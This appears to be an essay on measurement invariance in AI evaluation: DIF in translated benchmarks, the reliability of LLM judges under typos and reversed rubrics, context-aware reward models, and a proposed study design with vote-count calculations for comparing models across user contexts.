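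Their conclusion that science questions are more stable than others depends on the measure. Difficulty ranks agreed better across languages for science and medicine than for the other subjects. But the DIF test flagged 45% of questions in science, technology, engineering and maths, the highest rate of any subject, and 24% in the humanities. Questions can keep the same difficulty ranks even when the gaps in difficulty between them change a lot. The test also detects more DIF where it can estimate difficulty more precisely, so the differences between subjects may partly reflect precision.

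### What a hundred models can show

School tests usually have many pupils and a few dozen questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmarks often have fewer test-takers and far more questions than the standard software was built for, and that the AI models' abilities may be skewed or fall into clusters. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents that followed their advice, reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test-takers too few to estimate the properties of individual questions well. Jiang and colleagues recommend simulating answers from the fitted statistical model and checking whether the software recovers the values that produced them.

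In simulations reported in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), testing more models improved the estimates of each question's difficulty and discrimination. Adding questions did little for those estimates, though it improved the estimates of the models' abilities.

A rough calculation shows what this means for DIF. If n independent models answer a question and a share p get it right, the standard error of its difficulty is at least about

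SE = 1 / √(n p (1 − p))

If half of the 102 models answer a question correctly, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is 0.20, so a shift between two languages has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant. If 98% answer correctly in both languages, the shift has to exceed about 2. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes the extreme case, where every model passes or every model fails and the estimated difficulty tends to infinity. The larger error on questions that nearly all models pass or fail may be why the average shift was larger on Global MMLU than on MGSM even though fewer questions passed the significance test.

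The formula also assumes that the models are independent, and many aren't. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. Many were fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Dhar and colleagues chose their 102 models from the same leaderboard. If these behaved like 25 models with about four copies each, the standard errors would double, and a middling question would need a shift of about 1.1.

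The choice of software also affects the estimates. Dhar and colleagues estimated difficulty with a package called py-irt, which did substantially worse than other methods in the simulations with extra questions and models. They compared it with another method on their own data and found an average rank correlation of 0.93. That supports the order of difficulty but not the size of the shifts, because two methods can rank questions in the same order while one gives larger differences between them.

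None of this makes it likely that translation leaves most questions unchanged. The average MGSM shift is several times what independent sampling error would produce on questions of medium difficulty, and the rates are highest for Swahili and Telugu, as one would expect if translation or training data were responsible. The exact percentages are much less certain.

### Near ties between families of models

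DIF matters more to a leaderboard if it changes the order of the models. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang looked for questions that favour some families of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over others of similar ability. Their study compares groups of models, whereas the translation study tested the same models in every language.

The researchers used existing answers from between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks. They split the people and organisations that had uploaded the models into two halves. They used the answers of one half's models to find the questions with the least DIF between families, then scored the other half's models on only those questions. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process, so a model's own answers didn't influence which questions were used to score it.

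The low-DIF test kept half the questions and preserved the benchmark's balance of topics and difficulty. Dropping half of any test will change some close results, so Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random halves with the same balance. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF questions | Reversed on random questions (median) | Excess in points |
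|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | +28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | +16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | +24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | +19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

About half of the pairs would reverse if the two orders were unrelated, so the order of near-tied models on MMLU-Pro is almost useless for predicting their order on the low-DIF questions. The rankings as a whole barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.900 and 0.948, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families reversed.

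WinoGrande is the exception. Near ties reversed often there, but no more often than on random halves. Its questions still showed DIF between families, about as consistently as on the other benchmarks. Of the fifth of questions with the most DIF in one half of the uploaders, 38.5% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance. Reliable DIF in individual questions therefore doesn't have to change a ranking, since the effects may cancel when the question scores are added up.

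Part of the excess on the other four benchmarks does not come from differences between families. Near-tied models from the same family also changed order about 10 points more often than on random halves, even though a question that favours Llama models favours both models in a Llama pair. The excess was 7 to 18 points larger for pairs from different families. Its size also depends on how the researchers adjusted for ability. With a different statistical model, the four excesses were smaller, at 7.5 to 23.1 points, but still well beyond chance.

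A reversal suggests that a lead of less than one point depends on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to include. It doesn't show that the full benchmark had the order wrong. Zheng and Yang say their low-DIF questions don't define a better measure of ability, and no family gained from them on every benchmark. Vote-based leaderboards also have near ties, such as the seven-point gap between Arena's top two models, but this experiment doesn't show how changing the prompts would affect them.

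### Flagged questions that may belong in the test

Zheng and Yang also looked for what the flagged questions have in common. They matched 250 questions that showed high DIF in both halves with 250 similar ones that didn't. Two language models then labeled the questions without knowing which set each came from. None of the ten yes-or-no features they checked, such as whether a question involves space or time, reliably separated the two sets. The labels may have been too broad, and no human experts checked them.

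Reviewers of school tests often have the same trouble, and Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, offer a reason. They trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 English and maths questions answered by pupils in American schools, then estimated how much each word contributed to the predictions. Across eight pairs of groups, the wording explained 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF. It explained the most for girls and boys, and the least for Native American and white pupils, the pair with the least data.

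Many of the influential words named what the test was meant to cover, such as "summarize", "multiplication" and "equation". Words that favoured girls tended to appear in writing questions. Girls may write better than boys with the same total score. If so, the writing questions are flagged for the same reason as the few geometry questions in an algebra test, and removing them would take writing out of an English exam without correcting any fault.

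This explanation is plausible but rests partly on reading lists of words. Some of the influential words, such as "a" and "two", seemed meaningless, and a word can be correlated with DIF without causing it. Interpreting DIF in translated benchmarks requires the same caution. Suppose a question about American contract law is unusually hard for models in Japanese because they learned the subject from English texts. The question is appropriate if the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge of American law in any language, but unfair to a model tested in Japanese if the benchmark is meant to measure legal reasoning, and the DIF statistic is the same in both cases.

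By the ETS rules for the size of a difference, only about 1.2% of the school test questions had large DIF between girls and boys, while the average MGSM shift in translation would count as large. This comparison is loose because the school questions had gone through rules meant to prevent bias and the statistical models differ.

### Thousands of ways to format a question

Evaluators also have to choose how to present a question, such as what order to list the possible answers in. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, treats each combination of these choices as a group, as a school test might treat each country. It applies its method, PrismEval, to the answers of five open-weight models under 6,005 prompt configurations.

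An ordinary DIF test would not work here because each group contains the same five test-takers. PrismEval instead estimates the effect of each formatting choice across all the configurations that use it. Any remaining shift is specific to a task. For example, if numbering the options lowered accuracy a little on every task but much more on one, the general drop would be the effect of numbering, and the extra drop would be specific to that task.

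The models' scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive than others. Only a small set of tasks shifted in ways that these general effects couldn't explain, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in those tasks. Most of the prompt effect therefore seems to apply across tasks, whereas the translation study found large shifts in particular questions. The two results aren't directly comparable, because translation replaces all the words of a question and formatting doesn't change them. Prompts that change a task's difficulty and a model's ability at the same time also complicate PrismEval, and five models are a narrow basis for claims about how models differ.

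### LLM judges as examiners

Most preference evaluations need a judge, unlike benchmarks with answer keys. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 LLM judges the way exam boards test human markers, and registered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The judges marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 of them also marked 1,400 English essays by American pupils. Each judge marked every essay three times. Sunkavalli analysed the marks with the many-facet Rasch model.

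On ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, the judges' average marks for the same essays differed by up to 219 points. On average, Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below them. Yet all 12 judges correlated about equally well with the human marks, at 0.47 to 0.56, so an evaluator who chose a judge by its correlation with people would not have detected the difference. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most generous judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained human markers differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of the judges' severity was still 8 to 15 times what the human gap implies.

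Updates to a model also changed how severely it marked. Marks fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. A school that switched judges between terms could mistake the shift in marks for a change in its pupils' writing.

Pairwise votes avoid much of this. Sunkavalli's breakdown of the ENEM marks allows an estimate of what is left:

| Source of variation | Share of variance in the marks |
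|---|---|
| Essay, within the same topic | 56.7% |
| Judge's severity | 16.7% |
| Judge's particular reaction to an essay | 14.3% |
| Difference between repeated marks | 7.8% |
| Topic, and judges' reactions to topics | 4.5% |

When one judge compares two essays on the same topic, the severity and topic terms cancel. About 72% of the remaining variance comes from differences the judges agree on, 18% from the judge's particular reactions and 10% from inconsistency. But LLM judges can agree with each other without being accurate, and their judgments correlate only modestly with people's.

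Two of the registered hypotheses failed. Correcting for severity didn't reliably change which judges agreed best with people. Some judges swapped places, but chance could easily have produced even the largest swap, and the test could have detected only large effects. Sunkavalli had also expected updates to change a judge's severity without changing its agreement with people, but agreement changed too in four of the five updates tested.

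In an exploratory analysis closer to the question of user contexts, Sunkavalli used the human marks to put the marks for the Portuguese and English essays on a common scale, then checked whether each judge was equally severe on both sets. Five of the 11 judges were not. The shifts ran from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human marks. The sets differ in language, genre, scale and writers, so the cause is unclear. But when the judges gave the ENEM essays one overall mark instead of marks on five criteria, their severity on the same essays changed by −0.79 to +0.41. A correction measured with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another, even if the judge and the essays stay the same.

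A judge's severity can also depend on an essay's quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, all 11 judges were relatively harsher on better essays. Another set showed no such pattern, and on the last it tended to reverse. Shifting all of a judge's scores by the same amount would not correct this kind of bias. In a trial on the ENEM essays, adjusting each judge's average using 100 human-marked essays reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160.

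The audit is also relevant to ratings by criterion, which an evaluator needs for a factor model. A judge's overall impression of an essay can affect its marks on every criterion, which makes the marks correlate more than they should. When six of the cheaper judges marked each criterion in a separate request, this excess correlation roughly halved. An evaluator who collects all the ratings in one request could mistake the excess correlation for evidence that the criteria measure a single construct.

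### Typos and synonyms in the judge's instructions

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested whether seven judges measure the same thing under trivially different instructions. Besides the original instructions, each judge received a version with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The judges rated summaries, dialogues, chatbot responses and images on 20 criteria in all. The researchers treated each version of the instructions like a question on a test, with its own parameters:

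P(rating of k or more) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the response, which is the same for every version. The parameter α measures how closely the ratings follow quality, and β_k is the quality at which a response has an even chance of getting a rating of at least k.

Choi and colleagues required that at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflect real differences between responses. They also required the ratings to be about equally precise whichever version of the instructions the judge had read, meaning that responses with the same rating had a similar spread of quality under each version. GPT-4o met both requirements on 6 of the 20 criteria and Qwen3-30B on none. No judge met both on any of the image criteria.

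More detailed instructions often helped, but not always. On the naturalness of dialogue, GPT-4o's inconsistency score fell from 0.28 to the limit of 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned step by step. But adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the same criterion from 0.21 to 0.47.

A judge that meets Choi and colleagues' requirements may still lack scalar invariance, because the consistency requirement can miss a uniform shift in ratings. Suppose a typo made a judge rate every response one point lower. The same responses would still be grouped together, except near the bottom of the scale, so the spread within each rating would barely change and the judge would pass. The shift would appear in the β values instead.

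### The same rubric with the numbers reversed

Information about a user's hypertension may correctly change a judge's score. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested a change that should not affect the score. They reversed the numbers in a rubric, so that 1 instead of 5 meant "excellent", but kept the descriptions the same. They then converted the reversed scores back (on a five-point scale, by subtracting each from six). If a judge follows the descriptions, its converted score should match its score under the original rubric.

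Judges don't always repeat their own scores, so the researchers also ran the original rubric twice. They took the agreement between those two runs and subtracted the agreement between the original and reversed rubrics. The table shows the results for four of the seven judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries.

| Judge | Same score with identical rubric | Same score with reversed rubric | Difference in points |
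|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |

Reversing the rubric affected Gemma about four times as much as GPT-5.4, beyond their usual inconsistency. Both judges changed their answers about equally often with the reversed rubric, but Gemma almost always gives the same answer when nothing changes. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, answers changed more often with the reversed rubric than with an unchanged one in 34 of 35 cases, and by more than two points in 30. The researchers ran the open-weight judges at full scale, and the margins of error for the other judges are often much wider.

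Changing the rubric affected the rankings of the tested systems less than it affected individual scores. On BiGGen-Bench, which covers a range of abilities, five of the seven judges ranked the systems identically with either rubric. But GPT-4o-mini's two rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.29, and two judges ranked a different system first when the rubric changed. Averaging the scores from both rubrics slightly improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, but required running the judge twice.

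The reversal's effect also varied by criterion. For six of the seven judges, it was smallest for a summary's consistency with its source and largest for its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a response against something outside it. If so, judges should score accuracy more consistently than helpfulness. But their own results count against a simple version of this idea, because safety was among the most affected abilities on BiGGen-Bench even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

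All three studies of judges used ratings of single responses. On some benchmarks, Kim and colleagues derived pairwise verdicts from scores that the judge had given to each response separately. A judge that compares two responses side by side doesn't use a rating scale, so it can't misread one, and its severity doesn't need correcting. It can still react to irrelevant details of its instructions, but these experiments don't measure how often that would change its choice.

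## What an alignment evaluation comparable across contexts would require

Whether an evaluator needs comparable scores depends on what they want to claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, advise evaluators to state the claim first, then work out what evidence it needs. In their example, a high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that an AI system can solve textbook linear algebra problems, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Votes comparing models A and B can likewise support one claim and not another.

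### Five claims and what they need

| Claim | What must be the same across contexts | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B for these users | Nothing | Enough votes on these users' prompts, from judges who know what these users need |
| A beats B for all users | The quality that judges assess | A separate win for A in every context |
| A's lead is larger here than there | That quality, and how strongly votes or ratings respond to it (the loadings) | A confidence interval for the difference between the two leads |
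| A is safer for adults than for teenagers | The quality, the loadings and the judges' strictness (the intercepts) | Ratings instead of pairwise votes, and anchors |
| A is best overall | Depends on how the evaluator combines the contexts | A stated weight for each group of users |

The first claim concerns only one context, so it doesn't require invariance across contexts. Whether A is better for beginners doesn't depend on the standard experts use. The second claim requires a result from every context, because A can win the pooled vote and still lose badly with one group. But it concerns only the order of the models, so the size of A's lead doesn't have to mean the same thing in every context.

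If "best overall" means winning the most votes from a stated mix of users, the evaluator needs only each group's win rates and the mix. If it means having the highest average quality, the leads must also be comparable across groups. Suppose A's answers are one unit better than B's for beginners and half a unit worse for experts. If the two groups count equally, A is better by a quarter of a unit on average. But if beginners' votes depend weakly on quality (a loading of 0.5) and experts' votes depend strongly on it (a loading of 2), A's leads in log-odds are +0.5 and −1, which average to −0.25 and put B ahead.

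The evaluator also has to decide how much weight to give different qualities. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that preference leaderboards reward answers that seem helpful and put much weaker pressure on models to be correct, honest or safe. A model could rank first overall by votes and still not be the best choice for medical questions.

*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a useful template for writing claims as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. "A is safe for teenagers" becomes "the average safety of A's answers to questions about dieting from people aged 13 to 17". The longer version makes clear which prompts and users the evaluator has to sample.

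### What should change with the user

A judge's standard of honesty shouldn't depend on the user's politics. A response that invents a crime statistic is dishonest whichever party the user votes for. A safety rating for diet advice, however, should fall when the judge learns that the user has a history of anorexia. The judge can apply the same standard, such as the likelihood and severity of harm, to users with and without that history and still give different ratings, because the same advice is more dangerous for users who have it. In the factor model, the quality of the answer for the user has changed, while the intercept and loading have not.

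Whether a fact about the user matters depends on the criterion:

| What the judge learns about the user | Criterion | Should the rating of the same response change? |
|---|---|---|
| Political views | Honesty | No |
| History of anorexia | Safety of diet advice | Yes |
| History of anorexia | Factual accuracy of diet advice | No |
| Beginner in the subject | Clarity | Yes |
| Beginner in the subject | Factual accuracy | No |

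To check changed verdicts against a table like this, an evaluator needs a separate rating for each criterion.

A fact can also matter in some situations and not others, as the coffee drinker's preference does in *PairPref*. One version of that test offers the same four replies whether or not the preference should apply. One reply follows the preference, two set it aside but only one says so, and the fourth answers an unrelated question. The unrelated reply is meant to separate models that deliberately set a preference aside from models that fail to do the task. An evaluator could test judges the same way.

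### Why a stable judge can still be a bad one

Much of the work on LLM judges, including the studies of typos and reversed rubrics, checks whether scores stay the same when they should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a judge can pass every such test by ignoring its input. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives perfectly consistent readings in every room. They therefore measure two things:

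stability = P(verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter)

sensitivity = P(verdict changes after an edit that should matter)

A judge that always gives the same verdict has 100% stability and 0% sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Both average 50%, so a combined score can't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues recommend always reporting both figures.

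One study tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Take the claim "The drug may reduce pain in adults with arthritis". Deleting "with arthritis" makes the claim cover more people, and deleting "may" makes it more certain. A judge should react to both edits, but not to a change in word order or formatting.

To avoid testing language models against other language models' opinions, the researchers had three people decide which edits changed a claim. They kept a type of edit only if the annotators agreed at least 75% of the time, a threshold set in advance. Two of the five supposedly harmless types failed because the annotators disagreed about whether padding or an added explanation changed the meaning.

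The researchers then asked seven LLM judges for graded scores and chose each judge's cut-off so that its stability was at least 90%. The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |
| Average of all seven | 94.5% | 31.9% |

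Llama 4 Scout tied for the highest stability but had the lowest sensitivity. An evaluator who selected a judge by stability alone could choose one that misses nine out of ten important changes. The judges detected 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier (such as changing "some" to "all") but only 21% of those that removed a hedge like "may".

These figures probably understate what the best judges can do. Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and the edits were deliberately minimal. Requiring 90% stability also lowers sensitivity, because more small score changes fall below a stricter cut-off. But the argument that stability can't establish validity doesn't depend on the exact figures.

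To apply the test to user contexts, an evaluator would edit the user's profile and keep the response fixed. Adding a history of anorexia should lower the safety rating of ordinary diet advice, but changing the user's political party should not. Chen and colleagues' definition of sensitivity counts any change of verdict, so the evaluator should also require the rating to move in the right direction. People would again have to decide in advance which facts matter, and for diet advice they should include clinicians.

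### Preference models that take context into account

Researchers have also tried to build judges that use context well. Much of this work concerns reward models, which score responses and serve as the training signal for chatbots. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split a reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ_c be how much better one response really is than another in context c. Let Δ̂_c be the model's estimate when it knows the context, and Δ̂_g its estimate when it wrongly guesses context g. Then

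|Δ_c − Δ̂_g| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_g|

The first term on the right is the error that remains when the model is given the context, and the second is the effect of assuming the wrong context. Suppose that for a coffee drinker with hypertension, response A is 2 points worse than B. A model told about the hypertension estimates that A is 1.5 points worse, while a model that assumes a healthy user estimates that A is 1 point better. The second model's total error is 3 points, of which 2.5 come from the wrong assumption. Stating the context removes that part only if the model uses the context properly.

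To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better response depends entirely on the context. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A response about vitamins and food history is better for a nutrition class, and one about restaurant sales is better for a business competition. Without the context, every model scored about 50%, as intended.

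GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time when the context stated the relevant criterion, but 75% of the time when the context only described the student's situation. People scored 95% on a small sample of the situation descriptions. User profiles usually describe situations, so the 75% figure is probably the better guide to how well that model would have used them. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on similar examples reached 96%.

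Some models nearly ignored instructions that conflicted with their usual judgment. When told to rate bad responses higher, the smaller Llama 3 Instruct model still chose the ordinarily better response 87% of the time on one dataset, compared with 31% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Later work found that long profiles are a problem too. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 288 user profiles by combining real answers to the World Values Survey with invented style preferences. A full profile had about 200 statements about the user's values and four about style. The best judges chose the response that suited the user in fewer than 75% of cases when given the full profile, but in more than 99% when given only the relevant statements.

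The 99% is partly built into the test, because the researchers kept only examples that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly when given just the relevant statements. The drop to 75% is still informative, since the responses were the same and the judges had more information. An evaluator could shorten the profiles to avoid the drop, but then their choice of facts would influence the result.

A reward model can also learn about a user from earlier choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such models by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a user's past choices, so that they described someone with the opposite tastes. The models' predictions stayed the same in 86% of the cases they had initially got right. The models did use the past examples, which greatly improved their accuracy on the training data, but they seem to have relied on cues such as the topics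 of earlier questions. Some predictions should stay the same after the swap, because some responses are better for everyone. The study doesn't report how many, so 86% can't be read directly as a failure rate.

A judge can also follow a user's preferences too closely. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that follows a set of example choices so closely that it reached up to 89% accuracy on reversed preferences, even when the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses. That flexibility suits matters of taste, such as length and tone, but it would let each user change the standard for honesty. A judge therefore needs to treat some information about the user as preferences to follow, and use the rest only to assess whether a response is accurate, clear or safe for that person.

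### A study design

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare models A and B on questions about dieting from adults and teenagers. The evaluator collects questions from both groups, sets aside those that reveal the user's age, and uses the rest in both contexts. Each model answers each question once, without a user profile, and the evaluator keeps these responses fixed across contexts. A separate round can test responses the models write with the profile.

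Judges then see the fixed responses under one of four conditions: no profile, an adult's profile, a teenager's profile, or the teenager's profile with one irrelevant detail changed. They choose the better response and rate each one for safety, accuracy and clarity. Comparing the two teenager conditions measures stability, and comparing the adult condition with the original teenager condition measures sensitivity on questions where clinicians expect age to matter.

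The instructions should be identical except for the profile. Otherwise the instructions could explain a change in the ratings, as in the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge with a new rubric as a new measuring instrument. In its example, a vague rubric that calls for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers can lead a judge to reward a fluent response that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days.

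The evaluator assigns human judges to conditions at random. If dietitians judged the responses for the teenagers and members of the public judged those for the adults, a difference between judges would look like a difference between users. Each human judge should see a given pair of responses under only one condition, since they might remember their first answer and stick to it. LLM judges can see the pair under every condition, with a separate session for each.

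The order of the responses should be random too. In the MT-Bench data that Katoch and colleagues analysed, one model appeared second far more often than first, the reverse was true of another, and the judges tended to favour the second response. The evaluator should also give each judge an anonymous number. The Arena data that Moondra and colleagues used has no voter identities, so they had to treat every vote as coming from a different user.

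Both contexts also need anchors, which here are responses that clinicians have already rated for safety in both kinds of user. For example, a response recommending a 400-calorie daily diet is unsafe for almost anyone without medical supervision. If judges rate that response a point lower for teenagers and clinicians see no reason for the difference, the judges are probably applying a stricter standard to teenagers.

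### Combining people and LLM judges

People and LLM judges should assess some of the same comparisons. *DSArena* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents for data science, does this with 500 comparisons and fits separate rankings to the human votes and to each of three LLM judges' votes. An evaluator of diet advice would do the same within each context, because an LLM judge may match human judgments well on advice to adults but poorly on advice to teenagers.

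Agreement between LLM judges isn't enough to make an evaluation comparable across contexts. Roy and colleagues revised rubrics to make them harder to exploit, which reduced the share of deliberately flawed responses that received high scores from 46% to 36%. Agreement between judges hardly changed (from 0.53 to 0.52), so it didn't reflect the improvement. Even agreement with people can mislead. Chen and colleagues found that a program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, could predict 67% of MT-Bench's human votes.

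Truong and Koyejo describe a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of human votes to correct a large number of LLM verdicts:

estimate = LLM average on all comparisons + average of (human − LLM) on the shared comparisons

Suppose an LLM judge picks A in 60% of 2,000 comparisons. People also judge a random 200 of them and pick A in 50%, while the LLM picks A in 58% of the same 200. The corrected estimate is 60 − (58 − 50) = 52%.

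The correction removes the bias but may not save much human work. If the people and the LLM disagree on 20% of the shared comparisons, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the human votes alone. The 2,000 LLM verdicts add about as much precision as 30 extra human votes would. Giving the LLM verdicts a weight of 0.56 in both terms would raise this to about 100 votes. The method saves much more work when disagreement is rare. The evaluator also needs human votes in every context, because the correction has to be calculated separately for each one.

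### Thresholds and reporting

The evaluator should set the thresholds before collecting any votes. These include the minimum stability and sensitivity for a judge, how far an anchor may shift, and the smallest difference between contexts that matters. Otherwise it is easy to choose a tolerance that gives the preferred answer. For the survey questions about universalism, the answer depended on whether the test required exact or approximate invariance.

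Showing that two contexts give the same result requires a separate test, since a difference may be statistically insignificant only because there were too few votes. If the evaluator has decided that differences below five points don't matter, the whole confidence interval for the difference should lie between −5 and +5.

The evaluation report should first give each context's results, including the numbers of votes and ties and the anchors' ratings. It can then give a pooled score and state the weight of each context, so that readers with a different mix of users can calculate their own score.

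### How many votes it takes

To detect a difference between two contexts, the number of votes needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's win rates against B in the two contexts. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| A's win rate in the two contexts | Votes needed in each context |
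|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 |

The last row totals 3,120 votes for a single pair of models. Showing that A's win rate of 55% is above 50% for one group of users takes about 780 votes, so comparing two contexts takes four times as many votes as finding a winner in one. Showing that two contexts differ by less than five points takes slightly more, about 1,710 votes in each, even if there is no difference at all.

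These figures are for decisive, independent votes. If 65% of comparisons are ties, as on HUMAINE's safety question, getting 1,560 decisive votes requires about 4,460 comparisons. Repeated votes from the same person also contain less information than votes from different people. If each judge casts m votes in one context and the correlation between those votes is ρ, the evaluator needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many votes. With 20 votes per judge and a correlation of only 0.05, the evaluator needs 1.95 times as many, or about 3,040 decisive votes in each context.

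Detecting a shift takes fewer comparisons with LLM judges because they can judge the same pair in both contexts. If a fifth of their verdicts change between contexts, detecting a net shift of five percentage points takes about 630 pairs, each judged twice. This shows a shift in the LLM's judgments, which may differ from people's. An evaluator with a limited budget could use LLM judges to look for contexts where the results seem to change, then collect human votes in a few of those contexts and in a few others chosen at random. The random contexts are needed to catch differences that the LLM judges miss.

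### Objections

There may be too many contexts to test them all. The 48 combinations of expertise, age, purpose and language in the earlier example would need about 75,000 votes to compare one pair of models, and real users differ in many more ways. For benchmark questions, the US standards agency, NIST, distinguishes between estimating accuracy on a fixed set of questions and estimating it on the wider population the questions come from, and the two estimates have different uncertainties. Similarly, results from six chosen contexts can support claims about those six, but a claim about users in general requires a random sample of contexts.

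For the general claim, the number of contexts matters more than the number of votes in each. If A's lead over B varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 50 Elo points, ten random contexts leave a standard error of about 16 points, however many votes each one gets. Forty contexts would halve that error. But a random sample can miss rare dangers. If none of 60 random contexts produces dangerous advice, up to 5% of all contexts could still produce it. Evaluators should therefore select high-risk contexts, such as eating disorders, on purpose and report them separately.

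Invented profiles may also be unrealistic. Pitis and colleagues designed their examples so that people would agree on the answers, which made the examples easier than many real cases. Ghate and colleagues regard judges' scores on their controlled test as an upper limit on how well judges would do with real users. If they are right, a judge that fails with invented profiles will probably fail with real users too, but a judge that passes may still fail with real users.

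Truong and Koyejo suggest checking machine-written test questions against 20 to 50 human-written ones, and trusting them if their difficulty correlates above 0.8. An evaluator could similarly compare ratings for invented profiles with ratings for matched profiles of consenting real people. Twenty pairs would be too few, because the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.8 would run from about 0.55 to 0.92.

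A more serious problem is that judges may stereotype. A judge who learns only that the user is 68 might favour simple wording, although many people of that age are experts in the subject. A 25-year-old human judge imagining an older user can make this mistake as easily as an LLM judge can. It helps to describe needs instead of demographics, such as "has not used a spreadsheet before" instead of "is 68". But a very specific description can make it nearly obvious which response to choose, as in the study by Itzhak and colleagues.

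The best way to check an LLM judge is to have people from the relevant user group judge the same responses for themselves. If the LLM favours simple wording for older users much more often than older people do, it is probably stereotyping. This check works for preferences but not for safety, because users may not recognise advice that is dangerous for them.

The last objection is that evaluators may drop whatever varies and lose something that matters, such as tone for bereaved users. Suppose ten of 100 prompts are about dieting. Responses to the other 90 have an average safety rating of 6 for every user, but the diet advice gets 6 for most users and 2 for those with a history of anorexia, which lowers the overall average for those users to 5.6. An evaluator who dropped the ten prompts for failing an invariance test would report 6 for everyone and conclude that the model is equally safe for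 all users. The ten prompts make poor anchors, but evaluators should keep them in the evaluation and report their results separately.
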